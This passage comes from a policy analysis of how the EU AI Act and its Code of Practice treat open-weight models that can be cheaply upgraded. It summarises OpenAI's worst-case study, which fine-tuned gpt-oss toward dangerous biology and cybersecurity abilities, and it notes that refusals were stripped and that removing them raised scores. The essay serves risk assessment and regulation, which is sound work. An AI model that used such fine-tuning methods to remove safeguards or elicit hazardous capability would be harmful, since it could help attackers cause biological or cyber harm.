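- Safeguards must be robust enough for the way the provider plans to release the model. One example in the code is to keep the weights private at first and widen access gradually.
- The provider must tell the AI Office under what foreseeable conditions its case for the model's safety would no longer hold. A much cheaper upgrade method could be such a condition.
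- The provider must update its report if that case weakens materially, for example because further training has changed the model's abilities. The code doesn't specify whether training by outsiders counts.

If the risks turn out to be unacceptable, signatories must act, which can include withdrawing or recalling the model. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded, so nearly all the useful decisions about an open model come before its release.

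### Models below the line

These commitments don't apply to the developers of most models that people upgrade cheaply. According to the European Commission's FAQ, only providers of systemic-risk models have to evaluate and reduce their models' systemic risks.

The Alibaba model behind s1 was probably trained with too little computation to be presumed a systemic-risk model, so Alibaba would have no duty to assess systemic risks. Muennighoff and colleagues were far from becoming providers. If the upgrade had given the model a dangerous ability, the Act's rules for general-purpose models would not have required either group to look for it, unless the Commission had designated the model as posing systemic risk.

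This gap is partly deliberate. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting write that they assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They worry that the compute threshold will soon cover hundreds of models, and they suggest that the Commission also consider capability thresholds, mainly to keep the group small. A capability threshold set at the level of the newest models would still leave out a small model with an unusually good upgrade.

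Extending the full safety chapter to every open model would be excessive. The code suggests at least 20 working days for testing most systemic risks, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model that does school mathematics doesn't need that. A narrower duty would be easier to defend. Before release, the original developer would apply one or two well-known upgrades and run a short set of tests for dangerous abilities, then do more only if the scores are high.

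### What OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss

OpenAI released two open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. Before then, developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, so these refusal rates give little information about what a modified copy might do.

OpenAI accepts in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that assessing an open release should include testing the ways a malicious person could feasibly modify the model, including by fine-tuning. It set out to determine whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI's own safety policy calls for stronger safeguards, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

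Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and at least $1 million to spend on chip time, but unable to build such a model from scratch. That budget is at least 200 times the estimated cost of the most expensive adapter run described earlier. They then used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning methods to make gpt-oss-120b as capable as they could in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. They didn't release the resulting models.

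They compared the results with those of o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, which the company had judged to be below High, and with those of open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training | Reinforcement learning on biology questions, with a web browser | Reinforcement learning on 264 hacking-competition challenges, with a command line and a web browser |
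| Effect | Large gains on many tests, partly because the test version no longer refused to answer | A slight gain on professional-level challenges, within the margin of error |
| Compared with o3 | One point better on one of four internal tests, worse on the others | No better on any test |
| Main weakness | Still behind human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures | Solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints |

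SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four further biology tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than a version of DeepSeek's R1 with a web browser. Wallace and colleagues found that, on most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field, even after this training. Wallace and colleagues write that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability, and that the findings contributed to the decision to publish the model.

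OpenAI tested its own product, and the result supported a release it wanted to make. However, its researchers had better tools and more expertise than most attackers, and SecureBio's results support the same conclusion. The researchers also fine-tuned only gpt-oss, so they underestimated what people could get out of rival open models and made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it should.

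Other limits work in the opposite direction. The training sets were small and incomplete. For example, they lacked newly discovered flaws in real software. The tools around the model were simple, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more elaborate ones have helped in other studies. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, and some had margins of error several points wide. The result is a good estimate of what a skilled team could do in mid-2025, but it is not a guaranteed maximum.

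### Does better reasoning make a model more dangerous?

The gpt-oss study doesn't answer this question for cheap reasoning upgrades. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to reason, so Wallace and colleagues expected targeted improvements rather than a large jump in general ability. A chat model that had never learned to reason at length would have more room to improve.

Some of their findings suggest that a mathematics upgrade would add little danger by itself. They note that many harmful abilities depend more on combining knowledge about the world than on reasoning, and training on mathematics problems adds no knowledge of biology. On cybersecurity tasks, the model misjudged how long its tools would take, gave up on promising approaches too early and made poor use of hints. These failures had little to do with solving hard problems in a single answer, and a few thousand written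 solutions to contest problems would give the model no practice at avoiding them.

Training on written examples didn't improve scores either. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful attempts by a stronger internal model, a precursor of o3. This is essentially the trace method behind s1, applied to hacking challenges. Selecting the best of several candidate actions at each step brought only minor gains. In biology, taking the most common answer from several copies of the model brought no gain.

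But reasoning upgrades can also improve performance outside mathematics, as s1's gain on the science benchmark GPQA showed. Finding the fault in a failed experiment takes both knowledge and several steps of inference, so an upgrade might make a chat model that already has the knowledge better at it. If an upgrade mainly elicits what the model learned in pretraining, its effect on dangerous tasks depends on what dangerous knowledge the base model has.

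A developer could settle this by giving a chat model a published reasoning upgrade and running biology and cybersecurity tests before and after. Both versions would need to be ones that don't refuse requests, so that refusals can't hide a difference. The upgrade would cost tens to thousands of dollars, and most of the expense would be in the tests. For one of its biology benchmarks, OpenAI had experts write up 52 laboratory procedures that couldn't be found online and recruited 12 biologists with doctorates to provide a human score for comparison. Other developers can use such a test once it has been built.

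### Methods that don't exist yet

Before releasing a model, a developer can't test upgrades that haven't been invented yet. Muennighoff and colleagues built s1 from a Qwen model that Alibaba had already released, so Alibaba could not have tried the finished s1 recipe beforehand. It could have tried distillation in general, but not with the particular thousand traces that worked.

Pacchiardi and colleagues considered whether a provider could foresee certain kinds and amounts of modification and prepare for them, much as the Act allows for high-risk systems that keep learning after sale. This would require a mathematical limit on how far a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour. They know of no technique that provides one and are "sceptical" that anyone will develop one soon, because what a model learns depends on data that nobody has seen yet.

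Their doubt about guarantees is well founded, but the proposed duty is only to run tests. Regulators find crash tests useful even though the tests don't prove that a car is safe in every accident. A developer who tested three public recipes would learn what those recipes do and probably get some idea of what similar ones do, but would learn little about a new kind of training.

A large safety margin helps with the rest. If a model stays well below a dangerous level after a million-dollar attempt to make it dangerous, a $21 run is unlikely to succeed. The margin can still prove too small, because the upgrades described earlier show that a better method can beat a bigger budget, so the size of the remaining gap matters more than the money spent trying to close it.

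Researchers broadly agree that developers should do this kind of testing, even though they don't know how to do it rigorously. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes capability tests under hostile fine-tuning as a necessary step before an open release, and says developers should consider a range of likely variants rather than one finished product. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls for such analysis, but adds that it is still unclear how to estimate the worst case under realistic conditions. A law could therefore require a developer to run specified tests and publish the results, but it couldn't sensibly require proof that no upgrade will ever be dangerous.

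### After the weights are public

A company that keeps its weights private can watch how people use the model, refuse a fine-tuning request or shut off access. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that the developer loses all three options once people can download the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open-weight models as having "no undo button".

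Developers can't change or recall copies of an open model that others have downloaded. This counts against making them responsible for later upgrades, since they would have duties they couldn't carry out. If a new method made an old model more capable two years after release, the developer could do little except warn people. But the inability to recall a model also makes testing before release more valuable, because mistakes are permanent. A company that hosts its own model, by contrast, can fix problems it finds after release.

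Developers could also make dangerous upgrades harder. According to the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 experiment found that removing text about biological hazards from the pretraining data made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning hazardous biological abilities through fine-tuning as methods applied after pretraining did. OpenAI roughly halved the share of some biological datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model that had kept the full amount. Half the data may still be enough to learn from. Only the original developer can filter pretraining data, and it has to do so before the most expensive part of training begins.

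### Would heavier duties discourage open release?

If the original developer had to pay for expert testing and accept some legal risk, it might keep its weights private. Small groups, such as researchers, start-ups and hobbyists, would be the first to lose the base models that made upgrades like Tina and s1 possible. The Singapore Consensus warns that keeping some models closed could hinder open science or concentrate power. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the American government concluded in 2024 that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended building the capacity to monitor models and act as their abilities grow.

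*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that restricting open models would address only part of the problem, since many companies also let customers fine-tune closed ones, and that the most dangerous modifications use too little computation to reach any threshold for significant changes. This is a good argument against relying on the one-third criterion but a weaker one against testing before release, because tests would also work for closed models that customers can fine-tune. The companies that offer those models can still cut off a customer who misuses the service.

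The burden also depends on which models a rule covers. As *Beyond the Binary* notes, the ten most downloaded open models differ greatly in capability and risk, so a single rule would not suit them all. An exemption for models that score well below existing open ones would spare most developers here too, provided they applied a standard upgrade before comparing. The Code of Practice has a similar cybersecurity exemption, under which a provider doesn't have to protect a model's weights from theft if the model is less capable than one whose weights are already public.

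Wallace and colleagues warn against relying only on comparisons of this kind and recommend also considering a model's absolute capability. If each new model is only slightly better than the last, every developer can truthfully claim to have added almost nothing, while together they move open models up to a dangerous level. The researchers expect that even small open models could reach High if progress continues at a similar pace. A rule that exempted weak models would therefore also need a fixed capability level above which every developer must test, however many comparable models are already public.
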